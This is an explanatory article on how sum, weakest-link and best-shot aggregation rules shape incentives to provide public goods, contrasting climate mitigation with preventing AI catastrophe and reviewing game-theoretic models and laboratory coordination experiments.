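# Aggregate-effort and weakest-link public goods in climate mitigation and AI safety

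## Public goods and the three ways separate efforts combine

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one party's use leaves no less for others. Examples include a stable climate and the absence of smallpox. Economists sort public goods by how separate efforts combine. Some goods depend on the total of everyone's efforts, some on only the smallest effort, and some on only the largest. Climate mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, usually goes into the first group. Preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) often goes into the second, because one reckless developer might be enough to cause it. The sorting matters for treaties because it affects how much damage a single country or company can do by staying out.

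### Free riding

*Cross-Cutting Issues* (Barrett, Jacquet and colleagues, 2006) uses star-gazing as an everyday example. A dark sky is non-rival because one person watching a meteor shower doesn't spoil anyone else's view. It is also non-excludable. When households on a street switch off their outdoor lights, the sky gets darker for everyone there, including those who leave theirs on. A household that likes both stars and a bright porch does best when its neighbours switch off their lights and it keeps its own on. This is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If every household reasons this way, the lights all stay on, even though each household would gladly have switched off its own in exchange for a darker sky.

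A good is public only if no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes goods with only one of these properties. Ocean fish stocks are open to everyone, but once one fleet catches a fish, the others can't. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its owner can refuse to connect them. A stable climate is public because it reaches everyone and no country uses it up.

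A state can counter free riding within its borders. To provide national defence, for example, it taxes people, sometimes conscripts them, and fines or imprisons those who refuse. No body above the states has comparable powers. The United Nations cannot tax its members, as Barrett and colleagues point out, and a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join it. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that because countries are sovereign, asking them to cut emissions is much like asking private individuals to pay for a public good with their own money.

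The temptation to free-ride is stronger for some public goods than for others, and much of the difference comes from how contributions combine. *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the economic literature by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), counts this as one of four defining properties of such goods, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and the geographical range of the benefits.

### Three aggregation rules

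An aggregation rule determines how separate efforts combine into the amount of the good that everyone gets. Economists long assumed that the efforts were added together. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described two other rules and called the general idea the "social composition function". Below, x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts of the separate parties, and X is the resulting amount of the good.

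Addition is the easiest to picture. Suppose a village keeps a shared water tank for fighting fires, and each household carries buckets to it. The protection that everyone enjoys depends on the water level, and a bucket raises the level by the same amount whoever empties it. The rule is

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

and a good that follows it is an aggregate-effort good, or summation good.

Hirshleifer's own example of the second rule is a low-lying island called Anarchia, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells in detail. The sea threatens the island, and each owner builds a dike along his or her own stretch of shore. Water comes in over the lowest stretch and then floods all the land behind, so the height of that one stretch settles how safe everybody is. The rule is

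X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the good is a weakest-link good. Brooks collects further examples from the literature, among them a convoy that has to sail at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge for which each member of a community looks after one link.

For the third rule the usual case is an asteroid on course for the Earth. One successful interception protects everyone, as Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains, so if several countries build interceptors, only the best of them matters. Here

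X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the good is a best-shot good, which some writers call single best effort.

The table shows the result under each rule for three parties whose efforts are 2, 5 and 8, and how that result changes when only one party changes its effort.

| Efforts | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Smallest rises by one: 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Middle rises by one: 2, 6, 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
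| Largest rises by one: 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Smallest stops: 0, 5, 8 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Largest stops: 2, 5, 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Only changes within a column are meaningful, because litres of water and metres of earth have no common unit. The 15 in the first column therefore does not make the tank a better good than the dike. Under addition, an extra unit of effort adds the same amount whoever contributes it, and a party that stops takes away exactly what it contributed. Under the minimum rule, an extra unit counts only if it comes from the party doing least, and any party that stops reduces the good to zero. Under the maximum rule, the two smaller parties could stop without changing the result. Small changes in the middle party's effort matter only under addition.

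Classifying a public good requires knowing how it fails, because the same physical object can follow different rules. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a wall around a city. If the builders' work all goes into the wall's general strength, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb it where it is lowest, the minimum counts. If there are several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters. Varian is mainly interested in the reliability of computer systems, and he notes that many systems mix the three.

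Brooks thinks the standard account of Anarchia is wrong about what the parties can do on their own. A nervous owner can build a dike around all of his land, including the inland side. Suppose the island is a square and two people own half each. A dike along the whole coast takes four lengths, two for each owner. The nervous owner can instead build three lengths, two along his shore and one across the middle of the island, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour then wants protection too, she needs only two more lengths, because the dike across the middle already protects her inland side. Together they have built five lengths instead of four, but neither depends on the other's diligence as the minimum rule supposes. The objection does not apply to every weakest-link good. It is hard to see how anyone could make a chain bridge safe to cross by strengthening only his own link.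 Brooks also accepts that once the two owners rely on a common dike along the coast, its lowest stretch determines how well both are protected. The minimum rule therefore holds only where the parties have no affordable way to protect themselves separately, which has to be established case by case.

The three rules are extremes, and other rules fall between them. The economist Todd Sandler presented a list of eight rules at the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA, 2023). In a weighted sum, efforts add up, but a unit from one party counts for more than a unit from another. With a threshold, the good appears only once contributions pass some level. The weaker-link good probably matters most for AI. Its smallest efforts count most, but the others can partly make up for them. One simple formula with this property is the harmonic mean, which for the efforts 2, 5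 and 8 is 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/5 + 1/8), or about 3.6. Raising the weakest effort from 2 to 3 increases the result to about 4.6, while raising the strongest from 8 to 9 increases it only to about 3.7.

### Barrett's five classes

Scott Barrett, who wrote the opening chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues*, applied these ideas to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, describes its core as a spectrum that runs from goods a single country can supply, through aggregate-effort goods, which need some or most countries, to goods that need every country. Barrett added two classes that have no formula of their own. Mutual restraint covers goods that states supply by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination covers goods that they supply by all doing the same thing. The following table gives the main entries from Barrett's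 summary of the scheme, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

| Class | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping, stopping an outbreak at its source, geoengineering | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, preventing drug resistance, securing nuclear materials | Yes, except where coordination is enough |
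| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, protection of the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, bans on nuclear testing | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No, but enough countries have to take part |

The last column follows from what each country stands to gain. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary that follows Barrett's book closely, gives the example of astronomers discovering an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. A single rich country would have enough reason to pay for the whole defence without being forced. Anomaly is a little less confident, since the leaders of each capable country would still prefer that another one paid. Coordination needs no force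 for a different reason. Once its neighbours have settled on a side of the road, for example, a country has no wish to differ. Gibraltar moved its traffic to the right in 1929 because its drivers kept meeting Spanish ones, and Barrett and colleagues report that Sweden switched in 1967 for the same reason.

Smallpox helps explain the exception in the weakest-link row. Eradication is as pure a case of the minimum rule as the real world offers, because a disease that survives anywhere in nature can return everywhere. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources argues that the disease would still exist if health workers had failed to contain that one infection. But Barrett and colleagues put the total extra cost of eradication at only about $100 million and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, much of it from vaccinations that countries no longer had to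 give. The last country to harbour the disease had every reason to eliminate it, provided that it was able to. The campaign mostly needed organisation and help for poor countries. Countries have less incentive to prevent drug resistance, because a country that is careless with antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria that spread abroad, and it bears only part of the harm.

Three of Barrett's examples are relevant to comparing climate and AI: climate change mitigation, which he lists under aggregate effort; securing nuclear materials, under weakest link; and nuclear non-proliferation, under mutual restraint. The two nuclear examples are in different classes even though a single state could do great harm in either, so the harm one party can do is not enough to tell the classes apart. A country that holds plutonium must guard it, and a thief will look for the store with the worst guards, whereas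 a country without nuclear weapons only has to refrain from building them.

The classes also overlap more than the table suggests. *Cross-Cutting Issues* lists protection of the ozone layer both as a summation good, because total emissions of the harmful chemicals count, and as a case in which countries gain by mutual restraint. Both descriptions are right, because the first three classes concern how efforts combine and the last two concern how the parties act, so a good can belong to one of each. AI Impacts later applied the scheme to AI and also used more than one class. It put the technical problem of making a very powerful AI system safe under single best effort, and the need for governments not to seize the benefits of such a system for themselves under mutual restraint.

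Anomaly raises the more basic objection that Barrett sometimes calls something a public good when people disagree about whether it is good. Anomaly's example is a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. This criticism does not apply to preventing a disaster that would kill people in every country. It may apply to "AI safety" in a broader sense, because governments disagree about what an AI system should be free to say or do.

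### Climate and AI as contrasting cases

Warming depends on total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Texas or Gujarat, and Resources notes that the concentration in the atmosphere reflects the sum of all countries' emissions. If one country does nothing, the others lose the cuts it would have made but still benefit from their own. The size of that loss depends on how much the country emits. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to have a significant effect, so mitigation could succeed without them. If a very large emitter did nothing, the other countries could make up for the missing cuts only at great expense, if at all.

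With AI, the worry is about a single failure. A frontier developer is a company or state project that can build AI systems near the leading level of capability. Current examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An AI catastrophe is an event in which such a system, through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions, causes death or destruction on a vast scale or permanently escapes human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that AI deployments cross borders, which makes some hazards hard for any one actor to manage, and that institutions which favour stronger safeguards fear losing ground to faster rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, partly because the public would lose trust in all developers. Blomquist and colleagues describe a problem closer to addition, in which each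 developer or government spends too little on safety because it benefits from what the others spend, so total investment falls short. Suppose three frontier developers take precautions at levels 2, 5 and 8. If precautions add up, the world has 15 units of protection and gains from further care by any of the three. If protection depends on the weakest link, the world has 2 units, and the most careful developer could double its efforts without making anyone safer.

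## What each rule gives the parties reason to do

Suppose four countries face a disaster that would cost each of them $160 million and is certain to strike unless they protect themselves. Each unit of protection halves the chance of the disaster, and any country can produce a unit for $15 million. The table shows what protection is worth to one country, in millions of dollars. The expected loss is the damage multiplied by the chance of the disaster.

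| Units of protection | Chance of disaster | Expected loss to each country | Saving from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 160 | |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5 | 5 |

Each country chooses its effort separately to minimize its bill, which is its expected loss plus what it spends. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no country can lower its bill by changing only its own effort. The same figures lead to quite different equilibria under the three rules.

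### The sum

When efforts add up, a country compares its own saving from each unit with its own cost. The first three units would save it $80 million, $40 million and $20 million, so each is worth buying at $15 million if nobody else will. The fourth would save it only $10 million, so the countries stop at three units in total, whether one country buys all three or three countries buy one each.

A fourth unit would also save each of the other countries $10 million, so it is worth $40 million to the group. A fifth is worth $20 million. The group would do best with five units, but it stops at three because no country counts what its effort saves the others.

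The gap between the equilibrium and the best total widens as more countries share the danger. An extra country adds to the group's savings from each unit but doesn't change how any other country's own savings compare with its own costs, so the equilibrium stays at three units while the best total rises.

| Countries | Units in equilibrium | Best number of units | Combined bill in equilibrium | Lowest possible combined bill |
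|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 85 | 80 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 125 | 95 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 245 | 115 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 2,045 | 166 |

Varian proves that this pattern holds for identical parties whenever each further unit of protection does less good than the last. Free riding raises the countries' total cost by about 6 per cent when there are two of them and makes it twelve times as large when there are a hundred.

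### The minimum

Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection equals the lowest of the four efforts. If all four countries are at three units, one that drops to two saves $15 million in costs but loses $20 million in protection, so free riding leaves it $5 million worse off. One that goes up to four spends $15 million and gets no extra protection, because the others are still at three. The same reasoning holds at two units, at one, and even at zero, where a country that built one unit alone would waste its money.

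If every other country contributed four units, however, a country would do better to contribute three, because the fourth unit saves it less than it costs. Three units is its preferred level, the one it would choose if every country had to match it. Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that, in general, every common level from zero up to the lowest preferred level of any country is an equilibrium, and that there are no other equilibria.

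All four countries prefer the equilibrium with three units each, where each country's bill is $65 million, compared with $160 million at zero, $95 million at one unit and $70 million at two. It is also the best outcome for the group, because moving everyone from three units to four would cost $60 million and save $40 million. Identical parties therefore have no conflict of interest under the minimum rule, but they pay more for safety than they would under addition. With three units each, the four countries spend $180 million and still face a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster, whereas under addition $75 million would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent.

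Hirshleifer (1983) used this result in *From weakest-link to best-shot* to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, conditions are close to the minimum rule, and people who shirk also harm themselves.

The remaining problem is trust. Economists call this situation an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if it is confident that the others will. The confidence needed can be high. Suppose a country is sure that the others will build at least two units and is considering a third. The third unit costs $15 million and saves $20 million, but only if all the others build a third too, so the country needs to believe there is at least a 75 per cent chance that they will. If there are three others and they decide independently, each has to be about 91 per cent likely to build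 it. With nine others, the figure is about 97 per cent.

Hirshleifer expected the parties to settle on the best equilibrium. Varian gives a reason to expect this when they act in turn. A country that moves first and visibly builds three units knows that the others will want to match it, so the only equilibrium left is the best one. This argument doesn't apply when everybody moves at once, and Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported the idea that people simply pick the equilibrium that is best for all.

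Trust is harder still when the parties don't know one another's costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) studies parties that know only their own costs. A party with moderate costs suspects that someone else has higher costs and will do less, so it reduces its own effort to avoid waste, and the others expect this. Even the best equilibrium then falls short of what everyone would accept. In an example calculated from the paper's formulas, most parties have very low costs, and a party with no costs would want one unit. With two parties, the average level is 0.82, against 0.83 if they knew each other's costs. With five it is 0.55 against 0.67, and with ten it is 0.09 against 0.50.

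In this model, it helps if the parties can report their exact costs before they act. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and it brings them to the level they would reach with full knowledge. Nobody gains by exaggerating, since a party that overstates its costs pulls the common level below the one it wants itself. Vaguer reports work less well. Barbieri and Malueg find that if parties can signal only whether their situation is favourable, not all of them will do so honestly.

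### The maximum

If only the largest effort counts, one country buys three units and the rest buy none. The country that buys them bears a total cost of $65 million, including its expected loss of $20 million, while each of the others bears only the $20 million loss. A second country could reduce the expected loss only by buying four units itself, which would cost it $60 million and save it $10 million.

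There are four such equilibria, one for each possible supplier, and each country prefers the three in which it is not the supplier. The countries can't split the job, because if three of them built one unit each, the group would have only one unit of protection. If they can't agree on who will be the supplier, two may duplicate each other's work, or everyone may wait. The supplier also stops at three units, although the group would prefer five.

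In this example the sum and the maximum produce the same amount, three units out of an ideal five. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is usually worse under the maximum than under the sum, and milder under the minimum. The example differs because it assumes that every unit costs the same. If a country's first unit instead costs $5 million, its second $15 million, its third $25 million and so on, sharing the work is much cheaper than leaving it to one party, and only the sum allows the parties to share it.

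| Rule | Units in the best equilibrium | Best number of units for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 (one from each country) | 5 |
| Minimum | 2 (from every country) | 2 |
| Maximum | 2 (from one country) | 4 |

### When the parties differ

Real parties rarely have the same stakes. In an unequal version of the example, each unit still costs $15 million, but the disaster would cost country A $640 million, B and C $160 million each as before, and D only $40 million. If each country could set the level of protection for everyone, A would choose five units, B and C three, and D one.

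Varian's model gives the general condition. Party *i* receives a value *vᵢ* if the system works and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort. If *P(X)* is the probability that the system works at protection level *X*, it wants more protection until

*vᵢ* × *P′(X)* = *cᵢ*

where *P′(X)* is the rise in that probability from a little more protection. The larger the ratio of *vᵢ* to *cᵢ*, the more protection the party wants. When efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio sets the level and the others free-ride on it. Here A buys five units and the other three countries buy nothing.

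Under the minimum rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level. D builds one unit, and the others have no reason to build more. A still faces a 50 per cent chance of losing $640 million, which it cannot reduce by building more itself. The group would do best at four units each, because the step from three to four costs $60 million and saves $62.5 million. The minimum rule therefore avoids underprovision only when the parties are alike, since a single party that cares little or finds precautions unusually expensive can keep the level low for everyone.

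This changes the effect of group size. If one in twenty countries in a large pool resembles D, a group of four drawn from it has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one such country, and a group of twenty has about a 64 per cent chance. Varian shows that when costs vary between parties, larger groups are more reliable under the sum, because they are more likely to include someone keen, and less reliable under the minimum. Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, examine a much wider range of rules and also conclude that the effect of group size depends on the rule.

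Under the sum rule, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does the work and the others free ride, even if one of them could do it more cheaply. That party may also be able to avoid the work by moving first. If A could publicly commit to building nothing, B or C would buy three units rather than face certain disaster. A's bill would then be $80 million, compared with $95 million if it bought five units itself, but everyone would have less protection. Varian proves that moving in turn never raises the total under the sum rule and sometimes lowers it. Moving in turn does help under the minimum rule, as the previous example showed.

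Varian goes too far in treating the maximum as equivalent to the sum, with the keenest party as the only supplier. If B already has three units, A would have to build five from scratch to get the level it wants, and its bill would rise from $80 million to $95 million, so it would rather build nothing. Cornes and Hartley show that any party can be the sole supplier if the level it prefers is high enough to stop the others from stepping in. B and C meet this condition, but D does not, because A, B and C would each rather build their own protection than rely on D's single unit.

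The sum and the minimum also call for different liability rules. Suppose a court makes one party pay for all the damage whenever the system fails. Varian shows that this works well under the sum if that party can prevent failure most cheaply. The others expect compensation and take no care, but their care isn't needed. Under the minimum, everyone's care is needed, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take any. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of due care and only a party that falls below it has to pay. Each party then does best by meeting the standard if the others meet it, and the parties know from the standard which of the many possible levels of care to expect from one another.

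### Between the sum and the minimum

Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula that covers the sum, the minimum and the weaker-link goods between them. Rank the efforts from smallest to largest and attach a weight to each:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The level of the good equals the sum of the efforts if all the weights are 1, and the smallest effort if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give a weaker-link good, and efforts of 2, 5 and 8 then produce 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. An extra unit of effort from the weakest party adds a whole unit to the good, while one from the strongest adds a quarter.

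Economists more often use a smooth formula that Richard Cornes introduced into this literature in 1993. In a version that gives every party equal weight it reads

X = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) ÷ n]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) controls how much strong efforts can make up for weak ones. At ρ = 1 the result is the average effort, which is the sum divided by the number of parties. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The result approaches the smallest effort as ρ goes to negative infinity and the largest as ρ goes to infinity. The next table applies the formula to efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

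| ρ | X | Value of a small extra effort by the weakest party, relative to the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | Equal |
| ½ | 4.7 | 2 times |
| −1 | 3.6 | 16 times |
| −5 | 2.5 | 4,096 times |
| No lower limit | 2.0 | The strongest party's extra effort is worth nothing |

The two formulas give different results when one party does nothing. If the weakest effort drops from 2 to 0, Hirshleifer's weights of 1, ½ and ¼ still yield 4.5, but the smooth formula yields zero whenever ρ is negative, however hard the others work. Both formulas describe weaker-link goods, so anyone who classifies a real problem as one has to specify whether a complete holdout would eliminate the good or only reduce it.

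Cornes and Hartley find that a good can come very close to the minimum rule without having nearly the same equilibria. For any ρ below 1, apart from special cases, there is a single equilibrium, and it does not approach the best equilibrium under the minimum rule as ρ falls towards that rule. In one of their examples, each party has an income of 100, divides it between its own consumption and the good, and values the two equally. Under the exact minimum rule, each party contributes 50 in the best equilibrium. As the smooth formula approaches that rule, each party's equilibrium contribution approaches 33 with two parties, 20 with four and 10 with nine.

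Free riding comes back under the smooth formula. Under the exact minimum rule, a party that does slightly less than the others lowers the good by the full amount of its cut. Under the smooth formula, when four parties make equal efforts, a small cut by one lowers the good by only about a quarter of the cut, because the other three efforts still count. Each party therefore bears the whole cost of its own effort but gets only about a quarter of the effect. Identical parties avoid free riding under the exact rule because one party's cut lowers the good by the full amount, which may not be true of a real good.

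Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use two small games to show how much the details matter. Two parties can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table gives the benefit each party receives before costs.

| Units supplied by the two parties | Benefit in the first game | Benefit in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
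| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

Both are weaker-link goods, because two units do more good when each party supplies one than when one party supplies both. The first game has seven equilibria. They include all the matching pairs, as under the minimum rule, and some unequal pairs, in which one party supplies less than the other or nothing at all. Several are equilibria only because a party would neither gain nor lose by changing its contribution, so a slight change in the numbers would remove them.

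In the second game, a single unit from one party achieves more and later units add less. There are only two equilibria, and in each, one party supplies one unit and the other supplies none. The supplier gets 1 and the free rider gets 3, though both would get 4 if each supplied two units. If each party can supply only 0 or 1 unit, this is the game of Chicken, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other gives way first. Changing a few payoffs has therefore replaced a problem of trust with a dispute over who supplies the unit. Arce and Sandler propose an institution that signals to each party what to do, so that the parties can coordinate on better outcomes without giving up much autonomy.

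### Paying for the weakest party

If one party's low effort holds the others back, they may gain by helping it, but only under rules toward the weakest-link end of the range. When efforts are simply added together, moving money among contributors usually changes nothing, as Cornes and Hartley recall from earlier work. If one contributor gives another $10 million, the recipient spends $10 million more on the good and the giver spends $10 million less, so the total stays the same.

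Under the maximum rule, a party can gain by helping the strongest party. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two parties each have an income of 8, and each party's well-being is its private consumption multiplied by the level of the good. If the first party is the supplier, it spends 4, and its well-being is 16 while the second's is 32. If the first party instead gives 4 to the second, in effect paying it to supply the good, the second becomes the only possible supplier and spends 6. The first party's well-being then rises to 24 and the second's to 36.

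Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, analysed gifts under the minimum rule as a two-stage game in which countries first decide what to give each other and then how much to spend on the good. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, set out a simple version with a rich and a poor country that have the same tastes. Each would like to spend a fixed share of its wealth, α, on the good. Without gifts, the poor country spends that share and the rich one spends the same amount, so the level of the good depends entirely on the poor country's wealth.

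Let the share be one third and total wealth 100, of which the poor country has 10. Both countries then spend 3.3 on the good, although the rich one could afford far more. To raise the level by 1 with cash, the rich country has to give away 3, because the poor country spends only a third of what it receives, and add 1 at home to match. The total cost of 4 is worth paying for a country that has 87 left for its own use. The rich country gains from giving cash until the poor country has 25.

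In general, the rich country gives only if the poor country's share of total wealth is below α ÷ (1 + α), which is a quarter in this case. If the poor country already has 30, the rich country gives nothing and accepts the lower level. When it does give, it gives exactly as much as serves its own interest.

The rich country can also pay for protection in the poor country directly. At a starting wealth of 10, the donor does best by giving 15 in either form, but the results differ.

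| | No gift | Cash gift of 15 | Protection worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the good | 3.3 | 8.3 | 15 |
| Left for the rich country's own use | 86.7 | 66.7 | 60 |
| Left for the poor country's own use | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10 |

Both countries gain whether the rich one gives cash or protection. The two forms of gift lead to different outcomes only when the gap in wealth is large. In that case, by the model's measure of well-being, the rich country prefers to give protection and the poor one prefers cash. If the poor country starts with wealth of about 21 to 25, it responds to donated protection by spending less of its own money on protection, and the outcome is the same as with cash. Below that range, it stops spending on protection, and the donor pays for both countries.

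A party can also be the weakest for reasons other than poverty, though the model assumes poverty is the cause. Country D, in the example with unequal losses, builds one unit because it has little to lose. If A sends it $45 million in cash, D keeps the money and still builds one unit. To get more protection in D, A must build it there or pay on condition that D does. Donating two units would not bring D's total to three, because D would then stop building its own. But if A supplies all three for $45 million, B and C will match them, and A's bill falls from $335 million to $170 million. A well-funded AI developer that takes few precautions would resemble D more than the poor country, and unrestricted money would do little to change its behaviour.

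With help of this kind, potential donors can free-ride on each other. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, observe that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into a summation good. Once outsiders can do the weakest party's work, it no longer matters who does it. If a second country had as much to lose as A, each would prefer the other to pay the $45 million. D's bill drops from $35 million to $5 million when A takes over, so a country in D's position may also gain by seeming even less willing to protect itself than it is.

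## What laboratory experiments show about the two rules

In theory, identical parties have no reason to free-ride under the minimum rule, but each has to trust all the others. Economists have tested how people behave in this situation by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games in a laboratory. Each player decides how much to contribute, and everyone's earnings depend on how the rule combines the contributions.

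### From two players to sixteen

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three rules. They expected the least free riding under the minimum and the most under the maximum. The results strongly confirmed this when players chose in turn and the second could see what the first had done. Cooperation is harder when players choose at the same time, but they still got part of the way to the best outcome.

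A year later van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported what happened when groups of 14 to 16 people played under the minimum rule. Each player secretly chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. A player's earnings in dollars were

0.60 + 0.20 × (smallest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

The table gives the earnings for some of the possible choices.

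| Own choice | Smallest choice is 7 | Smallest choice is 4 | Smallest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most if all choose 7, and nobody can then gain by choosing less. But a player who chooses 7 gets only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents.

The groups played this game ten times in a row. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that in all seven sessions the smallest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs did far better. When the same two people kept playing each other, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome. Players who changed partners between rounds did not reach it.

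The two findings are compatible because Harrison and Hirshleifer's games had only two players, as *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) points out. Players in a larger group need more trust in each other to choose high numbers. In a two-player version of van Huyck's game, choosing one number higher raises a player's expected earnings if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to go at least as high. With 14 others who decide independently, each of them has to be about 95 per cent likely to do so. A player who trusts the others slightly less chooses a lower number, which lowers the group's minimum and gives everyone else a reason to choose lower in the next round.

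Weber collected results from several versions of the game. The table shows how often groups of each size were at the top or bottom of the scale in the fifth round.

| Players | Groups | Smallest choice was 7 | Smallest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Cartwright and colleagues think that groups of three still do fairly well and that trust breaks down in larger groups. In Weber's figures, coordination already worsens with three players. None of the 24 groups with six or more players had a smallest choice above 3.

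### What helps larger groups

Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran a version in which effort above the group's minimum cost nothing. Players then risked nothing by choosing 7, and the groups quickly reached the best outcome. When wasted effort cost money again, they returned to 1, even though they had just succeeded together.

*When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), lists many other changes that help. Groups do better if success pays more, if they play more rounds for smaller sums, and, at least in small groups, if they see everyone's choice. Two teams eliminated the failure by making people pay to take part, one through an auction and the other through a fixed fee. A likely reason is that only people who expect the group to do well will pay to join, and the other players know this.

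Letting one player go first is less reliable. Varian argued that a visible first move leaves only the best equilibrium. This works for two players, but in a larger group the followers still have to trust one another. Cartwright and colleagues tested groups of four in which one player chose publicly and the other three then chose simultaneously. Some groups did well, but most stayed at low levels. It made no difference whether the leader volunteered or was picked at random. The researchers blame the leaders more than the followers for the failures. They also report that failures were less common, but still occurred, in three-player games where everyone chose in turn.

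Weber had more success by starting with small groups. Five groups that began with 12 players all ended up with a smallest choice of 1. Other groups began with two players and added more on a schedule that everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. When newcomers could see the results of every earlier round, several groups stayed above 1 at full size, and the best of them kept the smallest choice at 7. When newcomers waited in another room without seeing those results, the smallest choice fell to 1 every time. Weber suggests that large firms manage to coordinate when large laboratory groups can't because most firms start with a few people, and those who join later can see how the others behave.

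Talking helps too, but less in large groups. In one experiment that Cartwright and colleagues describe, a player read out a prepared statement urging everyone to choose high effort. The statement worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

### The sum and the minimum compared directly

A more recent experiment in Vienna tested the sum and minimum rules on 580 students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost 10 cents each in lost earnings, and the next ten cost 50 cents each. Every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15.

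Every member had to reach the threshold under the minimum rule, whereas only the group's total mattered under the sum rule. Some groups knew the threshold exactly, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number in a given range. Players exchanged nonbinding pledges before choosing their contributions. The table shows the average chance that a group's contributions would be enough.

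| Threshold | Needed from each player (minimum) | Chance of success (minimum) | Needed from the group (sum) | Chance of success (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 15 | 90% | 150 | 60% |
| Slightly uncertain | 14 to 16 | 46% | 140 to 160 | 74% |
| Widely uncertain | 10 to 20 | 15% | 100 to 200 | 50% |

Each percentage comes from only eight to ten groups. The falls under the minimum rule are too large to attribute to chance, but the differences between the three figures for the sum rule could be due to chance.

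When players knew the threshold, groups did better under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, as Harrison and Hirshleifer would have expected. Under the minimum rule, 99 per cent of players gave at least the 15 tokens needed from each of them. Under the sum rule, 14 per cent gave less than that, including 3 per cent who gave nothing. If one player gives nothing, the other nine have to average 16.7 tokens to reach the threshold of 150, and if three give nothing, the group cannot reach it.

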